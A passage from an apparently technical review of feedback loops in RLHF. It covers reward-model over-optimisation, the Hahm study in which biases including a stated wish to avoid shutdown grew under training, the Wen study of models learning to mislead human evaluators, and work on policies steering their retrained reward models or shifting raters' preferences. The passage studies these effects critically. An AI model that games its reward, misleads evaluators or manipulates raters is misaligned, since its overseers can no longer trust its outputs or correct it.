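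PPO training against this reward raised the bias rate from 0.194 to 1.00, and DPO on the same pairs had the same result. Hahm and colleagues also tried best-of-N sampling, which generates $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy. With $N = 16$, the bias rate rose from 0.20 to 0.60. Nine other biases, including brand promotion, sexist propaganda and an expressed wish to avoid shutdown, also increased under best-of-N sampling.

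Since a language model supplied the labels, the researchers checked them against people. Twenty participants from the recruitment site Prolific picked the best and worst of four answers to 50 prompts each. Of the 993 usable judgements, 36.05% favoured an answer with the word over one without it, and 1.31% favoured an answer without the word over one with it. Human raters would evidently have produced much the same skew, although the researchers didn't train any model on the labels from this check.

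The rise to 1.00 has two possible causes, and only the first involves influence on an evaluator. The reward model had learned to score the word highly. The policy's good answers also happened to contain the word, so any evaluator that rewarded quality would have selected it too. Hahm and colleagues tested the second cause with four outside reward models not trained on this policy's answers. On matched pairs, these models scored the version with the word higher in only 12.9% to 30.3% of cases. Best-of-N sampling with them still raised the bias rate, because the policy's answers with the word were much better than its other answers.

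To test the first cause, the researchers used reward models built on the skewed dataset to train two models in which the word had no link to quality. By the checkpoint with the highest win rate, the share of answers with the word had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. These models differ from the main experiment's, so the comparison is rough, but the dataset alone seems to account for a much smaller effect. The increase is also an example of a habit passing from one model to another, since neither of these models had written the answers in the dataset. In a further test, with mixed datasets, the bias grew under best-of-N sampling once 5% of the pairs favoured the word.

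The increase in bias depends on the correlation between the word and answer quality. Best-of-16 sampling tripled the bias rate, from 11.0% to 33.2%, even when answers with the word were only slightly better, but the rate didn't rise when answers with and without the word were about equally good.

Collecting labels again slowed the growth of the bias, but only after several rounds. In each new round, Hahm and colleagues sampled answers from the best policy so far, had GPT-4.1 rank them, added the new pairs to the old ones and trained a new reward model. They then restarted reinforcement learning from the original policy. The bias grew about as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth.

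The reason is that by then the policy was putting the word in nearly every answer, so most new pairs had it in both answers and carried no information about it. Such pairs rose from 3.12% of the dataset in the first round to 64.52% in the fifth, while pairs in which only the winner had the word fell from 41.21% to 16.88%. The fifth-round policy also improved less in quality. Three reward-modelling methods designed to resist spurious features did no better. Under PPO, two of them held the bias rate to 0.59 and 0.67 but produced much smaller gains in quality, and with the third the rate reached 1.00.

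Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the correlation into the model, and they say it is an open question whether it arises in ordinary training. Milder versions seem likely, since they cite earlier work in which reward models trained on truthfulness data showed a political bias. But a correlation as strong as the one in their main experiment would be surprising in a model not designed to have it, so the weak-correlation result is probably the better guide to what an ordinary pipeline might do.

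### Over-optimising a fixed reward model

As with the outside reward models, a policy can pick up an unwanted habit from an evaluator it has never influenced. The best-measured form is over-optimisation, in which answers get worse during training while their scores keep rising. This can happen because a reward model is only a proxy for human judgement.

Measuring the effect with people would take a huge number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used 90% of them to train smaller proxies and the rest for testing. They then optimised policies against the proxies and checked the gold score along the way. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gold score, set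 to 0 for the original policy, closely followed

$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning respectively. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy and on the method (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty). Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out. Past that point, if the formula still holds, the gold model would rate the trained policy below the one that training started from.

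The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Best-of-16 sampling, which tripled the bias rate in *Alignment Tampering*, moves a policy only a short distance by comparison. That distance, measured as KL divergence from the original policy, is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 1.8 for 16 samples and 10 for 60,000.

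Part of the effect arises because selecting for high proxy scores favors answers whose noise happened to be high. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 above average on the proxy will then, on average, be only 1 above average in true score. But noise of this kind would only slow the true score's rise. The gold score fell, so something else must have contributed, such as errors that become larger or more systematic as the policy moves into unfamiliar text.

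More labels delay over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues' proxies were hardly better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and every increase beyond that helped. Collecting four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference, but repeating the same ones four times made none. The KL penalty stopped the policy from drifting as far, much as ending training early would have done, but didn't make a given amount of drift any safer. A policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, which is reassuring, though both are tiny by current standards.

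DPO has the same problem even though it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score and found that the reinforcement learning formula above also fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the effect.

How far can a developer safely optimise against a given set of frozen labels? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simplified model in which the true quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the average improvement over the original policy is at most

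$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The label part of the limit has a simple explanation. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and labels say nothing about the rest, so the policy can't do better than picking the best answer among those $2M$. The best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average, which grows very slowly. If $p$ is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles the logarithm and so raises the limit by only about 41%.

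The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. A larger budget can't raise the limit and gives the model more room to exploit the proxy's errors. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

In all these experiments, the gold judge is a fixed network or formula, so no answer could have changed its standards. Over-optimisation happened anyway. The only loop is the ordinary one of reinforcement learning. The scoring rule had errors before the policy wrote anything, and training led the policy to exploit them.

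### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

An over-optimised policy might produce gibberish, which any rater would easily spot and reject. A worse possibility is that the reward model's errors resemble people's errors, so that exploiting the reward model also fools people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests this hypothesis in a widely cited experiment.

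They trained small models, now several generations old, on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They used two reward models for the passage task, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments by humans or GPT-4, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programming task, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests of their own. None of the data behind these rewards included text from the policy being trained.

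Afterwards, 35 freelancers judged the answers about passages, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and nobody saw the same question twice. Correctness hardly improved, but approval rose:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
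|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests the evaluators wrote, none of which were used in training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, correctness improved and approval of wrong outputs rose far less, which suggests that flaws in the original rewards were responsible.

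The same people made more mistakes judging the trained model's answers than the original model's, and the simplest explanation is that the trained model's answers were more misleading. Wen and colleagues describe this as RLHF weakening people's ability to evaluate, but the experiment doesn't show that any evaluator changed. Showing a lasting change would require evidence that evaluators who had read the trained model's answers became worse at judging the original model's answers too. The answers did influence the evaluators directly, but only in judgements that measured the effect of training and were never fed back into it. Optimising a fixed proxy was enough to produce that effect.

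Later work casts doubt on the size of the effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the policy saw only the first few hundred tokens of each passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left out the information needed to answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. Since the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, training could teach the policy little except how to sound right.

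Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose but accuracy didn't, on the passage task with the general reward model. They then gave both models the full text, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the gap between reward and accuracy disappeared. They concluded that the missing text fully explained the original result, but another of their runs doesn't quite support this. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, so the choice of model or the prompts must also have mattered. They didn't repeat the human study, retest the other reward model or retrain on the programming task, where they found less severe cuts.

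Some of the original researchers replied in a forum version of the critique. They said they had deliberately kept the passage from the reward model because real raters with little time can't check a long text either, and that many companies without the largest budgets also have to cut their inputs. The first point fairly describes hurried raters, but the paper hadn't mentioned either choice and had presented the setup as a standard pipeline. Wen and colleagues' results are best read as evidence of what can happen when the reward depends on very little information, and they provide little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The dispute is about how flawed the fixed reward was, and neither side claims that the policy changed the people behind it.

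### The four questions for frozen labels

The policy in training can't influence the raters or their labels. If there is a reward model, it scores the policy's answers, but its weights are fixed, so no answer changes how it scores later ones. In basic DPO, the policy doesn't generate any answers for an evaluator to judge. The policy can only exploit errors that were in the labels or the reward model before training began.

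The earlier checkpoint that wrote the compared responses, however, does influence the reward signal. Its outputs reached the raters and became part of the dataset. They affect the labels and any reward model trained on those labels, and the resulting reward then trains the checkpoint's successor. This feedback loop is closed, but it runs only once for each batch of labels. Hahm and colleagues have shown it in an engineered model, using a judge model in place of the raters.

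Training rewards a model for using this loop only to a very limited extent. DPO makes a response more likely when the rater preferred it, so it rewards an answer that fooled the rater. A reward model trained on that label also scores similar answers higher. But neither method rewards a response for changing how the reward model later scores other responses. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, any incentive to shape the dataset stays hidden, and the skew comes from habits the checkpoint already had.

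If an unrelated model wrote the responses, its habits can still end up in the policy, as they did in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. However, the resulting reward trains a different model, so the model that wrote the responses doesn't influence its own reward signal.

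## Online RLHF when the reward model is retrained on the model's new outputs

In online RLHF, the developer repeatedly asks raters to compare the current policy's responses, then retrains the reward model on the results. This repairs many of the mistakes that a policy could exploit in a frozen reward model, but it also lets the policy's outputs influence what the next reward model learns.

### One round of the cycle

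The procedure that Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, study has five steps:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt in a set.
2. Raters, or a model standing in for them, pick the better response in each pair.
3. The developer combines the new comparisons with those from earlier rounds.
4. The developer trains a new reward model on the combined data.
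5. Reinforcement learning optimises a policy against the new reward model, and that policy writes the responses for the next round.

The developer can keep all the old comparisons, a sample of them, or only the newest batch. Reinforcement learning can continue from the last round's policy or restart from the original fine-tuned model. If it restarts, one policy's habits can reach the next policy only through the comparisons and the reward models trained on them.

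The developer must also decide how often to repeat the cycle. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a version that gathers 400 batches of choices, trains a new reward model and a new policy from their starting points on all the data so far, and repeats. Shorter intervals improve the results but require training new models more often. The paper's own algorithm avoids this retraining by making small updates to the existing models as choices come in.

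### How often developers retrain

Anthropic and Meta typically repeated the cycle about once a week for their early assistants, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They gave crowdworkers access to a newly trained model and collected new comparisons from the conversations. For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the training data throughout, so the data always included judgements on text that its own models hadn't written.

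*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) reports that the original dataset contained few very good responses, which made it hard for a reward model to learn fine distinctions among them. Newer policies supplied more of these responses. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models trained online to those trained on the fixed dataset, although their ratings didn't match the reward models' predictions.

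Recent retraining schedules are harder to find. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) noted that outsiders couldn't fully access the data and training details behind Claude and Llama 2, and frontier developers have said little about the schedules for their 2025 and 2026 assistants. The pace of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o doesn't show how often it retrained a reward model between releases.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) partly describes a production system built on Llama 3.1 70B. A reward model selects responses for the fine-tuning data, which draw on periodically updated internal chats and user traffic. A small round of DPO follows, mainly to fix urgent safety and style problems.

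Some research methods update the reward model much faster. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that updates part of the reward model after every policy update, though without collecting new labels.

### How a policy steers its next reward model

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this cycle can go wrong even when every label is correct. An invented example shows how. Suppose that an assistant chooses how many pages $y$ to write, and that the true value of its answer is

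$$U(y) = 4y - y^2$$

The best answer is two pages long and is worth 4, while a four-page answer is worth 0. Raters always report the true value. The reward model can only multiply the length by a weight, $r_w(y) = wy$, so it cannot represent the true value at every length. If the policy writes $y$ pages, retraining sets $w = 4 - y$, which makes the score exactly right for that length.

At three pages, $w$ is 1 and the reward model correctly gives a score of 3. While $w$ stays at 1, longer answers score higher, so a one-step learner makes its answers a little longer. Retraining then lowers $w$ a little, and the process repeats until the answers reach four pages and $w$ is 0. The reward model then correctly scores the policy's answers as worthless. Each retraining corrected the score at the current length, but didn't correct the slope of the score with respect to length.

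A learner that accounted for retraining would do better. Its score after retraining is $(4-y)y$, whose slope is $4 - 2y$. At three pages the slope is $-2$, the sum of $+1$ from the longer answer and $-3$ from the fall in $w$, so this learner would shorten its answers to two pages.

Gauthier and colleagues derive the same split for any policy and reward model that meet certain conditions. They treat the cycle as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower responds to it. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, is the leader. The reward model, with parameters $\phi$, is the follower. Write $J(\theta,\phi)$ for the usual RLHF objective, the average reward minus the drift penalty, and $\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi)$ for the reward model's loss on responses from the current policy. Retraining to convergence gives the parameters $\phi^*(\theta)$ that minimise this loss, so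 the policy's objective after retraining is

$$F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$$

The gradient of $F$ is the direction in which a small change to $\theta$ raises it fastest. Since $\theta$ appears twice, the chain rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta F = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta J}_{\text{ordinary policy gradient}} + \underbrace{\left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\phi J}_{\text{parameter steering}}$$

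To find $d\phi^*/d\theta$, note that the loss is flat at its minimum, so $\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)) = 0$ for every $\theta$. Differentiating this condition gives

$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\mathcal{L}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to $\phi$. The policy affects the loss only by making some responses more likely than others. The derivative can therefore be written as an average over responses:

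$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathcal{I}(x,y)\,(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x))^\top\big], \qquad \mathcal{I}(x,y) = -H^{-1}\nabla_\phi \ell(x,y;\phi^*)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one response. $\mathcal{I}$ is called the influence function. Imagine giving one response slightly more weight in the training data and retraining the reward model to convergence. The influence function is the resulting shift in the reward model's parameters, per unit of extra weight. It is large when the reward model is badly wrong about the response and the other data do little to hold the relevant parameters in place.

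Putting the pieces together, following the full gradient is the same as running an ordinary policy update with a different reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{\phi^*}(x,y) + \langle \bar g,\, \mathcal{I}(x,y)\rangle$$

Here $\bar g$ is the direction in parameter space that most increases the policy's average reward. The term in angle brackets measures how far the shift caused by this response points in that direction. A response therefore receives its own score plus a bonus or penalty for how training on it changes the policy's average score.

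With squared-error loss, the added term is $(U - r)\,\bar g^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\phi r$. It is usually negative for a response the reward model overrates, because training on the true label would lower the scores of similar responses, and usually positive for one it underrates. Gauthier and colleagues therefore call the foresighted policy self-correcting. Elsewhere in the paper, they call sycophancy an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer its reward model, which is hard to reconcile with this formula as long as the labels are true.

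PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm of the same family, leave out the steering term. They sample a response, record its score as a plain number and make the response more or less likely based on that score. The reward model's weights are constants during this calculation, and retraining changes them later, in a separate process with its own loss. Trial and error could reinforce the steering effect only if the algorithm treated several rounds as one episode and credited early responses with rewards from later reward models.

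### Collapse in toy experiments

Gauthier and colleagues call it alignment collapse when a policy without the steering term exploits the reward model's errors and retraining fails to correct it. They first show this in a simulation where a response is a list of 50 numbers. Only the first three affect true utility, which peaks at 10 when each is 2 and the other 47 are 0. The reward model is a weighted sum of all 50, with small random weights on the irrelevant ones. In each of 300 rounds, the policy takes one step towards a higher score, and the reward model is updated one step to bring its score for the policy's response closer to the true utility. A penalty on large numbers stands in for the KL penalty.

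The ordinary policy put more and more into the irrelevant numbers, and its true utility fell. The policy with the steering correction came close to the optimum.

A proof for an idealised version, in which the policy responds perfectly to each reward model, helps explain the failure. The policy's best response always points in the same direction as the reward model's weights. Training on that response can change the weights' length but not their direction, so any initial error in direction remains. With the simulation's settings and starting noise of average size, the formula gives a resting point with a true utility of about 3.9 out of 10, and the reward model's score there is about the same. As in the page example, the reward model's error concerns responses that the policy never writes.

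Everitt and colleagues' grid-world agent also prevented a correction, by walking around the user. That agent gained reward by doing so, whereas this policy gets no credit for preventing the reward model's correction.

The second simulation replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. A response is now a list of ten numbers. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy takes 15 steps and the reward model then trains on the 50 most recent responses, five of them new. The ordinary policy moved towards the optimum, then drifted away, while the corrected policy settled close to it. The same pattern held across five random seeds.

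Gauthier and colleagues also tried to prevent the collapse without changing the policy's training. Enlarging both of the reward model's hidden layers to 256 units largely eliminated it. Keeping the last 500 responses instead of 50 didn't reliably help, but keeping the full history let the ordinary policy approach the optimum. A one-step learner can therefore do well in this environment if its reward model is flexible enough or is trained on enough past responses, so the collapse results from short-sighted training combined with a limited reward model.

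### Foresighted policy optimisation

The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds the missing steering term to the policy's objective, multiplied by a coefficient $\gamma$. Computing the exact term is impractical for a large network because it requires inverting $H$, which has a row and a column for every parameter. Gauthier and colleagues therefore replace $H$ with the identity matrix, use the gradient of the response's own score instead of the average $\bar g$, and use the reward model's current parameters instead of fully retrained ones. For squared error, this leaves

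$$-\,\big(r_\phi(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\|^2$$

This "relaxed" correction penalises a response in proportion to how much the reward model overrates it and how easily training could change the score. The developer doesn't know $U$, so a "lookahead" version estimates the correction from two successive reward models, as $r_{\phi_t}(x,y) - r_{\phi_{t-1}}(x,y)$. If the latest retraining lowered a response's score, the reward model was probably overrating it and may still be doing so.

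The derivation assumes that the reward model trains close to convergence between policy updates and that its loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single minimum. A neural network's loss generally isn't strongly convex, and in the small-network simulation this condition failed at all 81 checkpoints examined. The approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one that uses the inverse of $H$, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means identical directions.

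A larger concern is that both simulations used the relaxed correction, which gives the policy direct information about the true utility of its responses, while the ordinary policy received only the reward model's score. The simulations therefore can't separate the benefit of foresight from the benefit of better information.

The language-model experiment includes both corrections. The policy was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and the reward model was a smaller network with only its final layer trainable. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight responses of up to 32 tokens. The ordinary version selected the response with the highest reward, while the FPO versions used the corrected reward. The policy then trained to imitate the selected response. The reward model trained on a comparison between that response and one from a frozen copy of the original Llama model,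 which also supplied the preference labels.

Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions:

| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against ordinary RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
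| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

All three policies scored about 49% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so the correction didn't noticeably harm their other abilities.

The lookahead result is the fairer test because the relaxed version used the frozen model's judgements of all eight candidates, while the ordinary version used only its judgement of the response already selected. Lookahead FPO did not have this advantage, and its lead is small. The reported one-sided p-value is 0.029, or about 0.057 two-sided, and each method had a single training run. The estimate itself seems sound, since it got the direction of the reward model's error right for about 93% of candidates.

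The labels also make the result hard to interpret. The frozen model's preference labels were based on how predictable each response was to that model, which has little to do with truth or helpfulness. Since the policy began as the same model, rewarding predictable text may work partly as another penalty on drifting from its starting point. The relaxed version's answers were also sometimes evasive. When asked which Gulf state is called "the United what?", it replied that it had no information, while the model trained with ordinary RLHF correctly named the United Arab Emirates. The judge's instructions to punish confident falsehoods may have favoured this caution.

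The experiment supports the modest claim that a steering correction can improve the outcome of a small online pipeline. It doesn't show alignment collapse in a language model, because it compares finished policies and doesn't track whether ordinary RLHF got worse from round to round.

### Why foresight can help or manipulate

Gauthier and colleagues give a policy credit for its effect on the evaluator and get better behaviour. Carroll and colleagues' work on changing preferences seems to conflict with this, because in their example credit for later rewards is what makes it worthwhile to convert Bob to conspiracy theories. An obvious explanation is that Gauthier and colleagues' labels come from a fixed true utility, while Bob's standards change.

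The mathematics supports this. Suppose that the reward model trains to convergence with squared error on the current policy's responses, and that it includes a constant offset it can adjust freely. At the minimum, its errors must average zero, since otherwise changing the offset would reduce the loss. The policy's average reward after retraining then equals its average label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_{\phi^*}(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\text{label}(x,y)\big]$$

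A fully foresighted policy therefore maximises the labels it will receive, minus the drift penalty. If the labels always report true utility, this is what the developer wants. If the policy can change the raters, it includes the approval of raters the policy has changed. (With comparisons instead of absolute scores, the equality is only approximate, because comparisons say nothing about the overall level of the rewards.)

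We can test the explanation with the page example. Suppose the raters get used to what they read, so that when the assistant writes $y$ pages, their ideal length $c$ moves a quarter of the way from two pages towards $y$. They give an answer of $y$ pages the label $2cy - y^2$, which is the original formula when $c = 2$. The table gives the length each learner settles on and, in brackets, that answer's value by the raters' original standard. The foresighted learner receives credit for its effects on both the reward model and the raters.

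| Reward model | Raters | One-step learner | Foresighted learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only multiplies length by a weight | Fixed | 4 pages (0) | 2 pages (4) |
| Accurate at every length | Fixed | 2 pages (4) | 2 pages (4) |
| Accurate at every length | Adapting | 2 pages (4) | 3 pages (3) |
| Only multiplies length by a weight | Adapting | 6 pages (−12) | 3 pages (3) |

The explanation holds, but it leaves out the quality of the reward model. When raters are fixed, foresight helps only because the simple reward model has the wrong slope. When raters adapt and the reward model is accurate, foresight does harm because the learner lengthens its answers to make raters prefer longer ones. When raters adapt and the reward model is simple, the foresighted learner still does this, but it does much better than the one-step learner because the reward model's error is the bigger problem.

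Suppose the reward model is the simple one, the raters adapt, and the policy writes two pages, the length the raters originally wanted. The ordinary gradient through the answer is $+2$, steering through the reward model contributes $-2$, and steering through the raters contributes $+1$. The first two terms cancel, so only the manipulation of the raters pushes the policy to write more.

The exact FPO correction doesn't include this last term, because its derivation treats the rule for labelling a response as constant. So a developer could, in principle, credit a policy for its effect on the reward model without also crediting it for changing the raters. The lookahead estimate might not separate these two effects. If raters have come to like longer answers, the reward model's scores for long answers will rise from one round to the next. The estimate would then add a bonus for length, as if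 the rise showed that the reward model still underrates it. Gauthier and colleagues used a frozen labeller, so their experiment provides no evidence about this risk.

### When retraining repairs more than it reinforces

Retraining moves the reward model's predictions towards the labels. Suppose it scores a showy response 2 and a plain one 1, so it predicts that raters will choose the showy one 73% of the time. If they choose it only half the time, retraining on enough comparisons like this will shrink the gap between the scores towards 0. If they are easily impressed and choose it 80% of the time, the gap will grow to about 1.39. New labels therefore correct the reward model's mistakes about what raters choose, but they reinforce any mistakes the raters make.

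Wolf and colleagues measured the effect of retraining the reward model over four rounds. As in earlier work on over-optimisation, they used a large "gold" reward model, with 7 billion parameters, in place of human raters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the retrained reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, the gold model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions.

After one round, policies that drifted far enough from the fine-tuned model collapsed to negative gold scores. In the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the fine-tuned model kept positive scores at that distance. The retrained reward models also agreed more closely with the gold model, with most of the improvement in the first three rounds, but a small gap remained.

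Two choices made a large difference. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds gave the best results, which fits Gauthier and colleagues' finding that a full history prevented collapse. Restarting each round from the fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round couldn't recover once they had over-optimised, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Prolonged training had made their responses less varied, so later rounds had little variation to learn from.

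The new comparisons must also include pairs in which one response shows the bad habit and the other doesn't. Most of the new pairs in the late rounds of *Alignment Tampering* lacked this contrast. Fresh labels are most useful while the policy still produces both kinds of response.

Retraining does much less to correct a reward model's errors if the labels come from the reward model itself. Huang and colleagues take the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest in each group and train it to prefer the highest-scoring ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, likewise label a response good or bad depending on whether it scores above or below the reward model's expected score for that prompt. If such a model overrates showy responses, its labels will favour them, and training on those labels will tend to widen the gap in scores between showy and plainer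 responses, whichever a person would have chosen. A policy rewarded for its effect on this kind of reward model would gain by producing more of the responses that the reward model already overrates.

These methods can still help when the original scores are mostly right. Wang and colleagues raised average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%, and a policy trained with the improved reward model also did better. But such gains come from making better use of information already in the reward model, so correcting an error it makes consistently will usually require a label from another source.

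### The four questions for a retrained reward model

The policy's outputs enter the reward model's training data by design, because the new labels are meant to teach the reward model about the current policy. Their effect on the reward model's weights lasts until the next retraining, or longer if the developer keeps the old comparisons. The retrained reward model then scores the same policy, or its successor if training restarts from the fine-tuned model. Any pipeline of this kind therefore contains a feedback loop, including the weekly ones that Anthropic and Meta ran.

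Standard training doesn't reward the policy for influencing the next reward model. PPO and REINFORCE credit each response only with its score from the current one, so any incentive to steer the reward model stays hidden in Krueger and colleagues' sense. The policy's outputs still determine which of the reward model's mistakes the new labels can correct. So far, researchers have shown the resulting collapse only in small simulations, where not crediting responses for their effect on the next reward model made the outcome worse.

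## Online RLHF when the same raters come back

The feedback loop through a retrained reward model exists even if raters don't change how they judge. A second loop may run through the raters. Suppose a contracted rater judges this week's responses, the developer retrains the policy, and she judges the new policy's responses next week. If the first batch changed how she judges and the change lasts, her next labels will carry it into the reward model that trains the policy.

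### What could last from one batch to the next

The simplest way a model could influence its later rewards is by changing what a rater believes. A rater who keeps reading the same false claim in confident answers may come to accept it, and will then mark down answers that contradict it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), people who wrote a post with help from an opinionated model differed from a control group in a later attitude survey. A rater might also develop a taste for certain styles, such as headings or a warm tone.

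When both responses in a comparison come from the same policy, a rater's greater trust in that policy raises her opinion of both, so the effect mostly cancels out. Raters also often don't know which model wrote a response. Authorship labels can affect preferences. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people judging literary style picked the AI-written passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when they were swapped. But trust can also change how a rater reads. If the last 500 answers were accurate, she may stop checking figures, and then the better-looking answer wins more often.

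Finally, the written instructions can change. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes "criteria drift", in which people revise their grading criteria after seeing a model's outputs. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar revisions by domain experts who had already set criteria from their own knowledge. It leaves open whether the experts were learning something general or fitting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw.

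When a staff member revises the criteria, the change reaches every rater, including those hired later. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the InstructGPT researchers as saying that they wrote the labelling instructions themselves and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. Staff often revise instructions because they've noticed a fault, so a revision may well work against the model's habits. But if they write one of the current model's habits into the definition of a good answer, replacing the raters won't remove it.

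### How a shift in some raters reaches the policy

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work out what happens when some raters' judgements shift in the same direction. Let $p_0$ be the probability that an unchanged rater prefers response $y$ to response $y'$. For raters who have changed, the probability is $p_0 + \delta$. If a fraction $f$ of the labels comes from changed raters, the overall probability is

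$$\bar p = (1-f)\,p_0 + f\,(p_0+\delta) = p_0 + f\delta$$

A reward model that fits this probability exactly through the Bradley-Terry formula will change the difference between its two scores by

$$\Delta r = \log\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

At the optimum of the usual RLHF objective, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the odds of the policy writing $y$ rather than $y'$ are then multiplied by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$.

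Suppose returning raters supply 60% of the second batch of labels and the first batch has changed a third of those raters, so $f = 0.2$. Unchanged raters are indifferent between a warm answer and a plain one, while changed raters pick the warm one 65% of the time, so $\delta = 0.15$. The overall preference for warmth rises from 0.50 to 0.53, and $\Delta r = \log(0.53/0.47) \approx 0.12$. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of a warm answer rise by 13%. With $\beta = 0.1$, they rise by a factor of 3.3, and a policy that would have written the two answers equally often writes the warm one 77% of the time.

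Collecting more labels doesn't shrink $f\delta$, which is a shift in the average, not random noise. If raters at the same vendor tend to change together, the average shift stays the same but becomes harder to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard survey formula that divides the effective sample size by $1+(n-1)\rho$ for clusters of $n$ raters with correlation $\rho$. With one label per rater, clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

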